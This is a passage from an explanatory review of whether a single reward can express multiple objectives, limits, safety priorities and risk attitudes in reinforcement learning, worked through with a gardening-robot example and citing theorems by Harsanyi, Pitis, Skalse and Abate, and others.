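The proof assumes that any result for the leaves can occur together with any result for the flowers. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi relied on this assumption without stating it. The original theorem holds without it, but the weights may then not be unique. When the aims belong to different people, the theorem also requires everyone to use the same probabilities, and it can fail if the gardener expects rain and her husband doesn't. The weights can also be zero or negative. Pitis chose Pareto indifference over stronger conditions partly because one of the people might be a sociopath whose wishes should count against an option.

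### A weight is a rate of exchange

Suppose a perfect day means ten leaves gathered and ten flowers watered, and utility rises evenly with each count. Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 then make a leaf worth 0.04 and a flower 0.06, so one flower is worth one and a half leaves. This rate is the same whether the robot has watered one flower or nine. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) suggests that fixed rates suit goods traded on an open market, where prices provide the weights. Fixed rates are less suitable if the gardener cares much more about the first few flowers than about the last.

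If the weights are fixed, a single reward can express anything that a list of rewards can. The robot could keep separate totals for leaves and flowers and weight them at the end, or it could receive 0.04 for each leaf and 0.06 for each flower along the way. Both methods give the same result, because multiplying a sum by a weight is the same as multiplying each term by it. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) uses this fact to show that, for any fixed weights, at least one of the best policies always takes the same action in a given state. Standard learning methods therefore apply unchanged, which helps explain why weighted sums are, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), by far the most popular way of combining objectives.

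### A compromise that no weights select

Suppose the robot has one day of battery and loses time whenever it swaps the rake for the watering can. If it only rakes, it gathers ten leaves and waters no flowers, for a score of (10, 0). If it only waters, it scores (0, 10). If it does some of each, it scores (4, 4). Neither of the other two scores beats (4, 4) on both leaves and flowers, and a gardener could easily prefer (4, 4).

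Suppose an agent can score 10 on leaves and 0 on flowers, 0 on leaves and 10 on flowers, or 4 on both by doing some of each. No choice of weights makes the third option the best. If leaves have weight w and flowers have weight 1 − w, the three options score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4 overall. The first two scores add up to 10, so at least one of them is always 5 or more. If doing some of each scored 6 on both instead, it would be the best option for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

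On a graph of leaves against flowers, the point (4, 4) lies in a dent below the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a weighted sum can't pick out any compromise in such a dent. A designer who doesn't know about the dent may waste a lot of time adjusting weights. The robot waters all day at w = 0.49 and rakes all day at w = 0.51, and raising w from 0.51 to 0.99 doesn't change what it does. Hayes and colleagues similarly warn that doubling the reward for a power plant's output need not double the output.

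The gardener could also have the robot toss a coin each morning and spend the day on one job or the other. On average it would gather five leaves and water five flowers a day, which beats (4, 4) on both counts. This is better for her if she cares about averages, but it may not be if she cares about each day.

| Way of working | Average result | Equal weights of ½ | Smaller count each day, averaged | Smaller of the two averages |
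|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only rake | (10, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Only water | (0, 10) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Some of each | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a coin | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The last two columns use the same rule. Applying it to each day before averaging gives the expected scalarised return, and averaging first gives the scalarised expected return. Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a patient, who cares about the outcome of one course of treatment, and a commuter, who may be content to balance cost and comfort over many journeys.

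If only averages matter, the dent disappears. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that when policies may be random, maximising a weighted sum can reach every compromise that no other policy beats on all counts. But the sum may rate other policies just as highly. With equal weights, tossing the coin and raking every day both score 5, so a robot that maximises the sum has no reason to prefer the coin toss.

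The rule in the last column does favour the coin toss, and methods exist for optimising such rules. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the best policy mixes no more non-random policies than there are aims. This holds when each aim is measured by its long-run average and the score always improves if one aim improves and the others stay the same. With two aims, the robot therefore needs at most two non-random policies and a weighted coin to choose between them.

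However, no single reward can express this preference, even one that depends on the whole history of the day. In the last column, only raking is as good as only watering. Independence requires a coin toss between two equally good options to be as good as either, but here the toss is better. The economist Peter Diamond used a similar case against Harsanyi in 1967. If two people have equal claims to something that only one can have, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them.

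That objection has some force when people are involved, but leaves and flowers have no claim to a fair chance. A gardener who likes the coin toss is more likely thinking about results over a longer period. Suppose she checks the garden every second evening and cares about the smaller of the two counts for both days together. Doing some raking and some watering every day gives (8, 8) and scores 8. Alternating between them gives (10, 10) and scores 10. Tossing a coin each morning scores 10 if the two days differ and 0 if they don't, or 5 on average. Alternating is therefore best, and she can express this with one reward by counting over two days instead of one.

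### Rewarding the smaller total

If the gardener cares about each day separately, she can set the robot's reward each evening to the smaller of its two totals. Doing some of each then earns 4, and the other options earn 0 on average. So a single number can express her goal here, although she can't get it by adding the aims.

This doesn't contradict Harsanyi's theorem, because her overall preferences violate one of its conditions, Pareto indifference. They do satisfy all four axioms, since they rank lotteries by the average of a single number. Suppose one coin toss gives (4, 4) or (0, 0), and another gives (4, 0) or (0, 4). Each gives two leaves and two flowers on average, so they are equally good for both aims. But she values leaves and flowers together, somewhat as people value left and right shoes, so she prefers the first toss, where the smaller total averages 2, to the second, where it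 averages 0.

Adding can also favour a compromise if the gardener doesn't add the raw counts. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an example in which adding square roots favours five units of well-being for each of two people over ten for one and none for the other. In the garden, four leaves and four flowers score √4 + √4 = 4, while ten of one and none of the other score √10 + √0, or about 3.16. Square roots suit a gardener for whom each extra leaf or flower matters less than the one before. The sum in Harsanyi's theorem is a sum of utilities, and a count of leaves is a utility only if every leaf is worth the same to her.

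Both rules require memory. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, a post about their paper, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley point out that when chance plays a part, the best action depends on the totals so far as well as on the current situation. For instance, if the wind empties the basket at noon, the robot should go back to raking only if leaves are now the smaller total.

The gardener can reward the robot after every step instead of waiting until evening. Each reward is the change in the smaller total, as in Bowling and colleagues' history-dependent reward. When the totals are three leaves and two flowers, the next flower earns 1 and the next leaf earns 0. This also reduces the memory the robot needs, because the difference between the totals is enough to determine the reward. If each total runs from 0 to 10, the difference has only 21 possible values, compared with 121 combinations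 of the two totals.

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues warn in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that shaping bonuses may change the best policy if the designer adds them to the rewards before applying a rule like the square root. A bonus for approaching the basket would then count as extra leaves. They suggest keeping the bonuses as a separate entry in the list of rewards.

### Aims with different discount factors

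Even when adding is appropriate, the sum may not have a Markov reward. Suppose sweeping the path for this evening's guests is worth 2, with a discount factor of 0.5 because it soon stops mattering, and watering the seedlings is worth 1, with a discount factor of 0.9. If the robot can do only one of them now, sweeping is worth more. If it must choose one to do in two steps' time, watering is worth more, because sweeping is then worth 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 and watering 0.9² = 0.81.

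A Markov reward can't reproduce this reversal. Under the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, waiting multiplies the difference between two options by a number from 0 to 1. Here, two steps of waiting change the difference from 1 to −0.31.

The reversal also makes planning difficult. Pitis describes somebody who can work or play at each step. Play gives 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted returns produces these values:

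| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. But the person faces the same choice the next day, so the best plan is again to play that day and work afterward. The person ends up always playing, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that no way of combining the aims avoids this if the overall preferences depend only on the current state. The proof assumes the four axioms, Pareto indifference, and dynamic consistency, which means that today's preferences about tomorrow's choices match tomorrow's preferences. It also assumes that the method works for any discount factors and gives every aim some influence.

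Suppose two plans begin with the same action, and let D₁ and D₂ be the first plan's advantage over the second on each aim after that action. By Harsanyi's theorem, the overall advantage is w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ after the action and w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂ before it. Dynamic consistency requires the advantage before the action to be a fixed multiple of the advantage after it, whatever D₁ and D₂ are, which is possible only if γ₁ and γ₂ are equal.

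Pitis solves this by multiplying the weight on each aim by that aim's discount factor after each step. After playing once, the person gives play a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Always working is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the person starts work as planned. The reward for playing has become smaller because of what happened earlier, so it isn't Markov in the original state.

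It becomes Markov if the state includes one extra number for each aim, which is far less than the whole history. If each aim has a constant discount factor, a clock is enough, because the weights depend only on how many steps have passed. Pitis concludes that this pushes the reward hypothesis "to its limits", since general tasks consist of several objectives. The theorem rules out adding such aims without any record of the past, but the hypothesis still holds if the state can include a clock, much as it held for the two baskets once the robot could remember which one it had used.

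The clock raises a question about whose preferences count. After ten steps, the weight on play relative to work has fallen to about 0.3% of its original value. The person may still enjoy playing as much as ever, but every later decision still follows the first day's preferences. Pitis proposes a compromise that gradually forgets the old weights. In one example, the person slowly comes to value playing every ten steps. With a forgetting rate of 5% per step, the best plan is to play once, work for 23 steps, and then play every tenth step. The compromise gives up strict dynamic consistency, but by the first day's standards this plan is worth 3.163, only slightly less than the original plan's 3.200.

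The problem arises only if the discount factors differ. Pitis thinks it natural for them to differ when a household robot serves a married couple, but leaves open whether there is an "objective" discount factor that everybody ought to use.

### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

Weighted sums became part of a wider dispute when *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". A footnote in the paper distinguishes this claim from the reward hypothesis.

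Silver and colleagues give the example of a squirrel whose only reward is for not being hungry. To keep that reward high, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to store them and remember where it put them. It may also have to mislead other squirrels about where the nuts are. Researchers might otherwise treat each of these abilities as a separate problem with its own objective. Silver and colleagues also cite AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. It discovered new openings and learned to balance local battles against the position on the whole board, without a separate reward for either.

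They also conjecture that a powerful learner in a sufficiently rich environment could develop general intelligence from almost any reward, such as 1 for each round pebble it collects, but they do not guarantee how quickly it would learn. They say little about multiple aims, except that one reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and that solutions to special cases, including multi-objective learning in their view, do not usually generalise.

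Vamplew and colleagues replied that a single reward is a special case of a list of rewards, one with only one entry. They agreed that a single reward could produce knowledge and the ability to imitate, but doubted that it could account for the full range of social intelligence and language. For example, a speaker may want to persuade somebody and also keep that person's trust. They also pointed out that the brain values food more as hunger rises and drink more as thirst rises, so any common scale would have to change how it weighs one against the other. This is a good argument against fixed weights but a weaker one against a single reward, because the reward can depend on a state that includes how hungry the animal is.

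According to Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, Sutton responded to their 2015 presentation on the subject by saying that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". Bowling and colleagues later made the case for one number more precisely. They accept that lists of rewards can express preferences that a single Markov reward cannot, but only preferences that violate at least one of the five axioms. The smaller-total rule and the changing discount weights violate only the fifth, so a single reward can express them once memory is added. The preference for balanced averages violates independence, which adding memory within the day cannot fix. Limits that the agent may not cross are further cases of this kind, as are those in the related proofs by Skalse and Abate.

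Much of the case for lists is practical. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) says that in theory a weighted list gains nothing over one reward, but in practice it often works better because the separate rewards are easier to specify. Safety is a good example. Vamplew and colleagues compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligent machine that consumes all available resources to make paperclips. They would give such an agent separate objectives for safety and ethics. But a designer could also subtract points for harm from a single reward, and a list that left out harm would be just as dangerous as a single reward that did. Vamplew and colleagues argue more convincingly that designers are unlikely to get the balance right the first time, so they need to be able to see it and change it.

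Multi-objective reinforcement learning makes this easier by keeping the rewards separate during training. The robot learns how many leaves and how many flowers to expect from each way of working, and a separate utility function combines these predictions. Many programs learn a set of policies, one for each plausible utility function. Some use a single neural network that takes the weights as an extra input, so that experience under one set of weights also helps with the others. The gardener could then choose between (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) without guessing which weights would produce the result she wants. If a heatwave made the flowers more urgent, she could switch policies, whereas a robot trained on one combined reward would have to be retrained on a new one.

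Vamplew and colleagues' 2024 paper applies the same idea to a mining company that may break a supply contract to search for a richer deposit. The company knows the penalty for breaking the contract but not how much breaking it would harm its reputation. The program therefore learns a policy for each of many possible levels of harm, and the managers choose among these policies.

Keeping a separate total for each aim also makes decisions easier to explain. Hayes and colleagues imagine asking a robot why it broke a vase. A robot with a single reward can report only that swerving would have lowered its expected return by 3.451. If it keeps separate totals, it can report that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. The owner can then judge whether the robot overestimated that risk or gave it too much weight.

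Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley acknowledge that learning from lists of rewards generally takes more computation, and that the amount grows with the number of objectives. They also say the methods are less developed, because less than 1% of reinforcement learning research has gone into them. When a commenter on their post asked what the approach offers beyond the obvious consequences of splitting a reward into several channels, they answered that a single reward is harder to specify and can't adapt when people's values change.

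Hayes and colleagues cite one direct comparison, between two studies of how to control a clutch so that it engages quickly and smoothly. The first study used a single reward that covered both aims implicitly, and it found acceptable policies. A later study tried several utility functions with different settings, and some of its policies were better. The engineers had been satisfied with the earlier policies because they had not seen the alternatives.

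## Can one number express limits, priorities and having enough?

A single reward can express the goal of gathering enough leaves and no more, if the robot keeps track of its total. It can't express a limit on average damage or an absolute priority for safety, although a large enough penalty often produces the same behaviour as such a priority.

### A limit on average damage

Suppose the robot can work fast, gathering ten leaves and doing one unit of damage to the flower bed, or slowly, gathering six leaves and doing no damage. The gardener wants as many leaves as possible, but she will accept an expected damage of at most 0.5. This makes the job a constrained Markov decision process, which *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) defines as an ordinary decision process with one or more cost functions and a bound on each expected total cost. A cost function gives each step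 a cost, just as a reward function gives it a reward. The agent has to find the policy with the highest return among those that meet every bound.

If the robot works fast with probability p and slowly otherwise, it gathers 6 + 4p leaves and does p units of damage on average. The limit means p can be at most 0.5, so the best policy is to choose the speed by tossing a coin each morning, which gathers eight leaves on average.

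Suppose the gardener instead uses a single reward, with 1 for each leaf and a penalty of λ for each unit of damage. The expected return is 6 + (4 − λ)p.

| Policy | Leaves | Damage | Return, penalty 3 | Return, penalty 4 | Return, penalty 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 10 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Toss a coin | 8 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Always slow | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The robot always works fast if the penalty is below 4 and always works slowly if it is above 4. At exactly 4, all the policies tie, including always working fast, which does twice the damage she allows. So no penalty makes the coin toss better than both of the other policies.

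In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári (2020) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right penalty will solve such problems. An ordinary reward always has a best policy that involves no randomness, so a coin toss can at best tie with that policy. Szepesvári compares the tie to a game of rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks at random, Alice has the same chance of winning whatever she does, but Bob could exploit her unless she picks at random too.

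Under a limit, the best action can also depend on situations that the robot isn't in. Szepesvári shows this with two states, which on the lawn could be wet and dry days. Suppose fast work damages the flower bed only on wet days. If half of all days are wet, the robot can work fast every day. If 80% are wet, it can work fast on only 62.5% of the wet days. Under an ordinary reward, the best action on a wet day is the same however often it rains.

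Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis "appears to be limiting" for problems like this, but also shows that methods for single rewards remain useful. A program can raise the penalty when the robot does too much damage and lower it when damage is below the limit, while an ordinary learning method improves the policy. The penalty has to adjust faster than the policy. According to Szepesvári, nearly all published methods of this kind adjusted the policy faster, and in a small simulation that made the policy swing between its two extremes. When the penalty adjusted faster, the policy settled on the mix, but slowly and with a reward that kept changing.

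Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, extend the point to a wider class of goals, those that are convex functions of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Examples include constrained goals and learning to imitate an expert. They show that no reward function that stays the same over time can express these goals.

The gardener may not want a coin flip to decide what happens to her flowers. Szepesvári notes that randomness is hard to justify in products such as self-driving cars, where someone must account for each decision. She could instead have the robot work fast on the north half of the lawn and slowly on the south half, which also gathers eight leaves and does 0.5 units of damage. A reward with a penalty of 3 in the north and 5 in the south can single out this policy. But she has to find the policy first, and in general even deciding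 whether any non-random policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard.

### Is the reply a defence or a concession?

Bowling and colleagues reply that constrained goals can violate independence and continuity, so their theorem doesn't guarantee a reward for them. They use a small example with two actions, but the lawn example shows the same thing. Under the limit of 0.5, slow work is better than fast work. Mixing slow work evenly with itself still gives slow work, which gathers six leaves. Mixing fast work evenly with slow work gives the coin toss, which gathers eight leaves within the limit and is therefore better. Independence doesn't allow the preference to reverse like this.

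The gardener prefers the coin toss to slow work and slow work to fast work, so continuity requires some mixture of the coin toss and fast work to be exactly as good as slow work. No such mixture exists. Adding any chance of fast work to the coin toss pushes expected damage above 0.5, which makes the mixture unacceptable. With no fast work added, she is left with the coin toss, which she prefers to slow work.

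This correctly explains why no reward works, but it defends the hypothesis only if reasonable goals never violate these axioms. The gardener's limit has an odd consequence once the coin comes up "fast", because the robot is then certain to do one unit of damage. If it applies the limit again at that point, it has to toss again, and keep tossing until the coin comes up "slow". It gathers eight leaves on average only if it treats the first toss as binding.

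On the other hand, people often set limits on averages. In one of Szepesvári's examples, a robot must maintain a certain success rate while running cheaply and smoothly. People find this goal coherent even though each attempt either succeeds or fails. Anyone who gives this reply therefore concedes that rewards can't express some goals that people have. The reply would work as a defence if these people really cared about something other than the average, as they sometimes do. A gardener who allows 50 units of damage over 100 days may care about the actual total, which the robot can track. She can then express her goal with a reward that depends on this total, unless she finds even the smallest chance of exceeding the limit unacceptable.

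### Several limits at once

Limits can also pick out sets of policies that no single Markov reward can. The robot in the earlier example has to put two piles of leaves in the same basket without being able to see what the baskets hold, so the gardener accepts LL and RR but not LR or RL. Suppose she uses two rewards. The first gives 1 for putting the first pile in the left basket and −1 for putting the second pile there, and the second reverses the signs. Without discounting, LL and RR score 0 on both rewards, while LR and RL each score −1 on one of them. She can therefore accept exactly the policies that score at least 0 on both.

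Miura (2023) proved in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that acceptable policies can always be separated from unacceptable ones by a list of rewards, each with a minimum that a policy must reach, if no policy is random and no acceptable policy behaves exactly like an unacceptable one. The list never needs more rewards than there are unacceptable policies. If policies may be random, such a list exists if and only if no mixture of acceptable policies takes every action in every state exactly as often as an unacceptable policy does.

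A single reward with a minimum is enough only if no mixture of acceptable policies matches any mixture of unacceptable ones. The basket example fails this test because an even mix of LL and RR uses each basket half the time for each pile, and so does an even mix of LR and RL.

Randomness is also a problem for the two limits. A robot that tosses a separate coin for each pile scores 0 on average on both rewards, so it passes both limits even though it splits the piles half the time. Miura also leaves out the maximising part of a constrained process, so the limits sort policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones but don't rank those within each group.

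### Putting safety first

The gardener may want the robot to minimize the risk of injuring a child and to consider leaves only when two policies are equally safe. As we saw, refusing to accept any added risk in exchange for more leaves violates continuity. In 1954, the mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out what happens without that axiom. As Shakerinava and colleagues state the theorem, preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence exactly when a ranked list of utilities represents them. To compare two lotteries, we average each entry in the list separately and compare the first averages. If those are equal, we compare the second averages, and so on. Researchers call this order lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first are the same.

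Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how long the list has to be. Shakerinava and colleagues found a simple case in which two entries are enough. Their axiom, Safety First, assumes one outcome so bad that any lottery that could produce it is worse than every lottery that couldn't. If continuity still holds for everything else, the gardener has to compare policies first by their probability of avoiding that outcome and then, if those are equal, by their expected utility when it doesn't happen.

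They also work out the rewards for decisions over time when preferences are memoryless. An injury has a utility of (−1, 0) and ends the run. If what follows a safe step has a utility of (u₁, u₂), the utility including that step is

(u₁, (1 + u₁)r + γu₂)

where r is the reward for the step and γ its multiplier. Here u₁ is minus the probability of a later injury, so 1 + u₁ is the probability of getting through safely. If the robot gathers two leaves and then faces a 10% risk of injuring somebody, the leaves count as only 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, because leaves are worth nothing on an afternoon that ends in an injury.

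Ranked lists preserve independence, so they avoid the oddities of limits on averages. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, as with ordinary rewards, some policy without randomness or memory is best from every starting state. Their proof assumes every entry in the list is discounted, so it doesn't cover the formula above, where the safety entry is not discounted.

One comparison of the methods uses a robot that has to reach a target beyond an unsafe area. The robot goes around the area when it is given a ranked list or a risk limit of zero. It takes a shorter path through part of the area when it is given a penalty or a risk limit above zero.

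### When a large weight is good enough

The gardener may not need a list. Suppose she scores each policy by its expected number of leaves minus W times its probability of injury. If the risks of any two policies are either equal or at least 0.001 apart, the safer policy gains at least 0.001 × W from its lower risk. Expected leaves differ by at most ten, so the safer policy always scores higher if W is above 10,000.

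If she doesn't know the smallest difference in risk, she can't be sure that any weight is large enough. With W at one million, an extra risk of one in a million offsets only one leaf, so the robot will accept that risk for two leaves. If she raises W to a billion, the robot will still accept an extra risk of one in a billion for two leaves.

A garden with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many policies without randomness or memory, so there is a smallest nonzero difference in risk among them. A large enough weight on safety therefore makes the right policy best. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that one number may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. But one number still can't reproduce the whole ranking. A robot that idles all afternoon may be slightly safer than one that gathers ten leaves and takes a risky shortcut one time in a billion. The ranked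 list puts idling first, but a weighted sum puts the leaves first unless the weight on safety is enormous, and for any weight we can make the shortcut rare enough that the leaves still come first.

Most gardeners would prefer the weighted sum's result here. If going outside carries any risk, a robot that strictly puts safety first will stay in the shed, because it considers leaves only when two options are exactly as safe as each other. Shakerinava and colleagues say that ranked lists suit only aims that can't be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice. They mention an earlier algorithm that allows some slack on each aim, so a small loss of safety can be acceptable.

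A large weight also magnifies errors in the robot's risk estimates. If W is 10,000, an error of 0.001 in the estimated risk counts for as much as all ten leaves.

### The general result

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved a theorem that covers both limits and priorities. It applies to any rule that ranks all policies, including random ones, by their expected returns under several Markov rewards, with the environment and discount factor fixed. A single Markov reward can give the same ranking as the rule only if some weighted sum of the original rewards does too.

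This theorem resembles Harsanyi's but doesn't follow directly from it. Harsanyi's conditions apply to all lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, whereas the number of possible runs may be infinite and policies can produce only some of the lotteries over them. Skalse and Abate apply their theorem to four rules that a single Markov reward can express only in special cases.

| Rule | Exceptions |
|---|---|
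| Rank by one reward and use the others in turn to break ties | All rewards that distinguish between policies rank them identically or in exactly opposite orders |
| Maximise the smallest expected return | One reward has the smallest return under every policy |
| Reach as many minimums as possible | Every minimum is one that all policies reach or none do |
| Maximise one reward while another reaches a minimum | Both rewards rank policies identically, no policy exceeds the minimum, or every policy reaches it |

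In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, an earlier version of the paper, Skalse and Abate drew the title's conclusion from these results and similar ones about risk and possibility. The conclusion depends on defining a task as a ranking of every policy. A Markov reward can always make one chosen policy best if that policy has no randomness or memory, but they prefer the stricter definition because, as Pitis argued, an agent may never find the best policy. That is a good reason to care about the ranking, but it doesn't require every random policy to be ranked exactly right. They leave open how much an agent would lose if a designer approximated one of these rules with a single reward.

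### Disliking risk

Skalse and Abate also consider someone who prefers a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists usually model this preference with a curved utility function, such as the square root of the total reward. The guaranteed reward then has a utility of √5, about 2.24, while the gamble has an expected utility of ½√11, about 1.66.

Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards have the same discount factor of at least 0.5, and their returns put every conceivable run in the same order, then one return equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. A second Markov reward therefore can't express a curved function of the original return, which rules out the standard risk-averse utilities (exponential, quadratic, logarithmic, and those based on powers such as the square root).

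"Every conceivable run" includes sequences of states that could never happen in the environment. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that curved returns can be possible if only runs that could happen count. A running total works because, once the state includes the number of leaves gathered so far, no run can jump from two leaves to nine in one step. The gardener can then set the reward for each leaf to the amount it adds to the square root of the total, which is 1 for the first leaf, 0.41 for the second and 0.32 for the third.

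In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires and colleagues call this running total the stock. Without discounting, their construction works for almost any utility curve in tasks with a fixed maximum length. With discounting, multiplying the total by the discount factor must also shrink the gap between its utility and the utility of zero by a fixed factor. For tasks that may go on forever, they also assume that the curve is never steeper than some fixed limit.

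A penalty for variance also discourages risk, but a reward can't express it, even with a running total. Suppose the gardener scores policies by the average number of leaves minus 0.2 times the variance, and rain washes out half of all afternoons. Gathering ten leaves on dry afternoons gives an average of 5 and a variance of 25, for a score of 0. Gathering nine gives 4.5 − 0.2 × 20.25 = 0.45. Gathering only five gives 1.25, the best possible score. The robot therefore leaves half the lawn uncleared on dry afternoons to make its results vary less. Without rain, ten leaves would score higher than nine. Independence requires this preference to stay the same when both options carry the same risk of rain, but here it reverses.

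Bowling and colleagues discuss the variance penalty but attribute the problem to their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, and say that a larger state solves it. In their example, chance gives the agent 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses to add 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, the best policy is to add the other number, so that the total is always 1. An agent can follow this policy only if it can remember the first number. If it can, a reward of 1 for a total of exactly 1 makes the policy best.

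That part of the diagnosis is right, but the example also violates independence. A certain total of 2 is better than a certain total of 1. Now suppose chance gives the agent 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it gets 0, it will finish with 1, and if it gets 1, it can finish with 1 or 2. Choosing 2 raises the average by 0.5 and the variance by 0.25, so finishing with 1 is better when the penalty per unit of variance is above 2. Mixing both options with the same alternative, a total of 1, therefore reverses the preference, however much the agent remembers. A larger state lets the agent follow the best policy, but no reward can rank all policies as the variance penalty does.

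Ávila Pires and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that paper, later proved a theorem supporting this. Even with a running total, a reward can express a goal about how the total is distributed only if the goal is to maximise the expected value of some function of the total. Minimising variance doesn't meet this condition, because variance measures distance from the policy's own average, which changes with the policy. However, the gardener can penalise the squared distance from a fixed number, such as eight leaves, since that is a function of the total.

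She might instead care about the average of her worst 10% of afternoons, which finance calls conditional value-at-risk. This isn't the expected value of a fixed function either, but a reward can still help to find the best policy. For each target b, a program looks for the policy that maximises

b − 10 × (average shortfall below b)

and then picks the target with the highest result. For a given target, this is an ordinary problem with a running total. With the right target, the solution also has the best possible average over the worst 10% of afternoons. However, the right target depends on the environment, so the gardener can't simply write it into the reward in advance.

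### Having enough

The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1956 that organisms generally "satisfice", meaning that they do well enough rather than maximise. The simplest way to express this is a capped reward, such as 1 for each leaf up to the tenth and nothing after that. However, the robot may still put great effort into making sure it has ten.

Ávila Pires and colleagues show how to keep a total within a range. If the gardener wants between 8 and 12 leaves, the score can be minus the distance from that range, so that 6 leaves score −2 and 13 score −1. To match this score, the robot receives a reward of 1 for each leaf up to the eighth, 0 for the ninth to the twelfth and −1 for every leaf after that. Maximising this reward finds a policy that always ends within the range, if one exists. Otherwise, the robot keeps the average distance from the range as small as it can.

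Because the stock can start at any number, a single agent can also learn to meet different targets. An agent that tries to bring its stock to zero will gather three leaves if the stock starts at −3 and five if it starts at −5. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained one agent this way to play the video game Pong, and it could finish with various scores they specified.

Suppose the gardener wants an absolute guarantee. She accepts only policies that are certain to gather at least eight leaves and considers all others equally bad. She prefers eight leaves to none, but if each comes with a 50% risk of a washout, she finds both gambles equally unacceptable. This violates independence, so no reward can express it, even with a running total. She probably does prefer a 99% chance of eight leaves to a 50% chance, though, and a reward of 1 for reaching eight leaves would express that preference.

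Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue against the reward hypothesis using the idea of having enough. An organism has to regulate its temperature, acidity, water and food supply, each of which has lethal limits. They grant that having several needs doesn't defeat the hypothesis, but argue that a need is a minimum to satisfy rather than a quantity to maximise. Gathering food while keeping risk within the limit for survival is then a constrained process. Such a process can violate independence, and its best policies may all be random, such as foraging half the time.

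Hamidi and Deacon go from lethal limits to limits on averages without enough support. An animal dies if its temperature is too high now, even if its average temperature over all possible days is fine. A reward of 1 for each step that the animal stays alive expresses this kind of limit, as long as the state includes its temperature. This reward also satisfies independence. A limit on average risk would violate independence, but Hamidi and Deacon don't show that organisms have such a limit.

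They also argue that completeness fails because evolution produces organisms in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, that no single ranking can compare. But a grasshopper's own goals don't have to rank it against grass. And if survival only means passing a threshold, it gives a complete ranking with two grades. They cite experiments in which agents with several competing "selves" did better in complex, changing environments than agents with one reward. The experiments are evidence about how well agents learn, not about which goals a reward can express.

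### Staying able to go back

The gardener may also care about what the robot is able to do. For example, she might want it to always be able to return to the shed. The robot can meet this requirement without ever going back, as long as it avoids ditches it can't climb out of. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, after the philosophical term for facts about what is possible or necessary. They define a modal reward as one that may depend on how the environment works as well as on the state and the action. Here, such a reward could subtract 1 whenever the robot enters a place from which it can't return to the shed.

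They prove that in any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies exactly as the modal reward does. The gardener can work out which places have no way back and subtract 1 for each. But no ordinary reward does this in every environment, unless the modal reward's dependence on the environment makes no real difference to the ranking. If somebody fences off the path by the pond, some places may lose their way back, and the gardener's fixed list will then be wrong.

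Skalse and Abate think that a separate reward for each environment isn't good enough, because the designer would have to know the environment in detail, and reinforcement learning is meant to let an agent learn in an environment that nobody has fully described. A gardener with one small garden, though, may find it easy to describe in that much detail.

Modal goals also don't fit the definition that Bowling and colleagues start from, in which goals are preferences between histories. Suppose the robot does exactly the same things on two afternoons, but on one of them the shed door is locked and no one notices. The histories are identical, so under that definition the gardener can't prefer the afternoon when the robot could have gone back.

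Modal goals can help when a robot is trained in a simulation before it works in a real garden. Skalse and Abate suggest telling it to avoid both danger and places from which it could quickly reach danger, in case the simulation understates the risks. They add that modal terms can naturally express ideas from research on side effects. For example, a robot that must stay able to restore the garden to its original state should avoid uprooting the shrubs, even if the gardener never thought to mention them.

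## Why do people write the wrong reward when a right one exists?

People often use a reward to mark an action as correct or a situation as good, but a reinforcement learning agent tries to maximize the total reward. Rewards that make sense as feedback can therefore lead an agent to repeat the same loop of actions to collect more of them. Experiments have found members of the public using rewards as feedback when training imaginary dogs, and people who work on reinforcement learning doing something similar.

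### Rewards as praise

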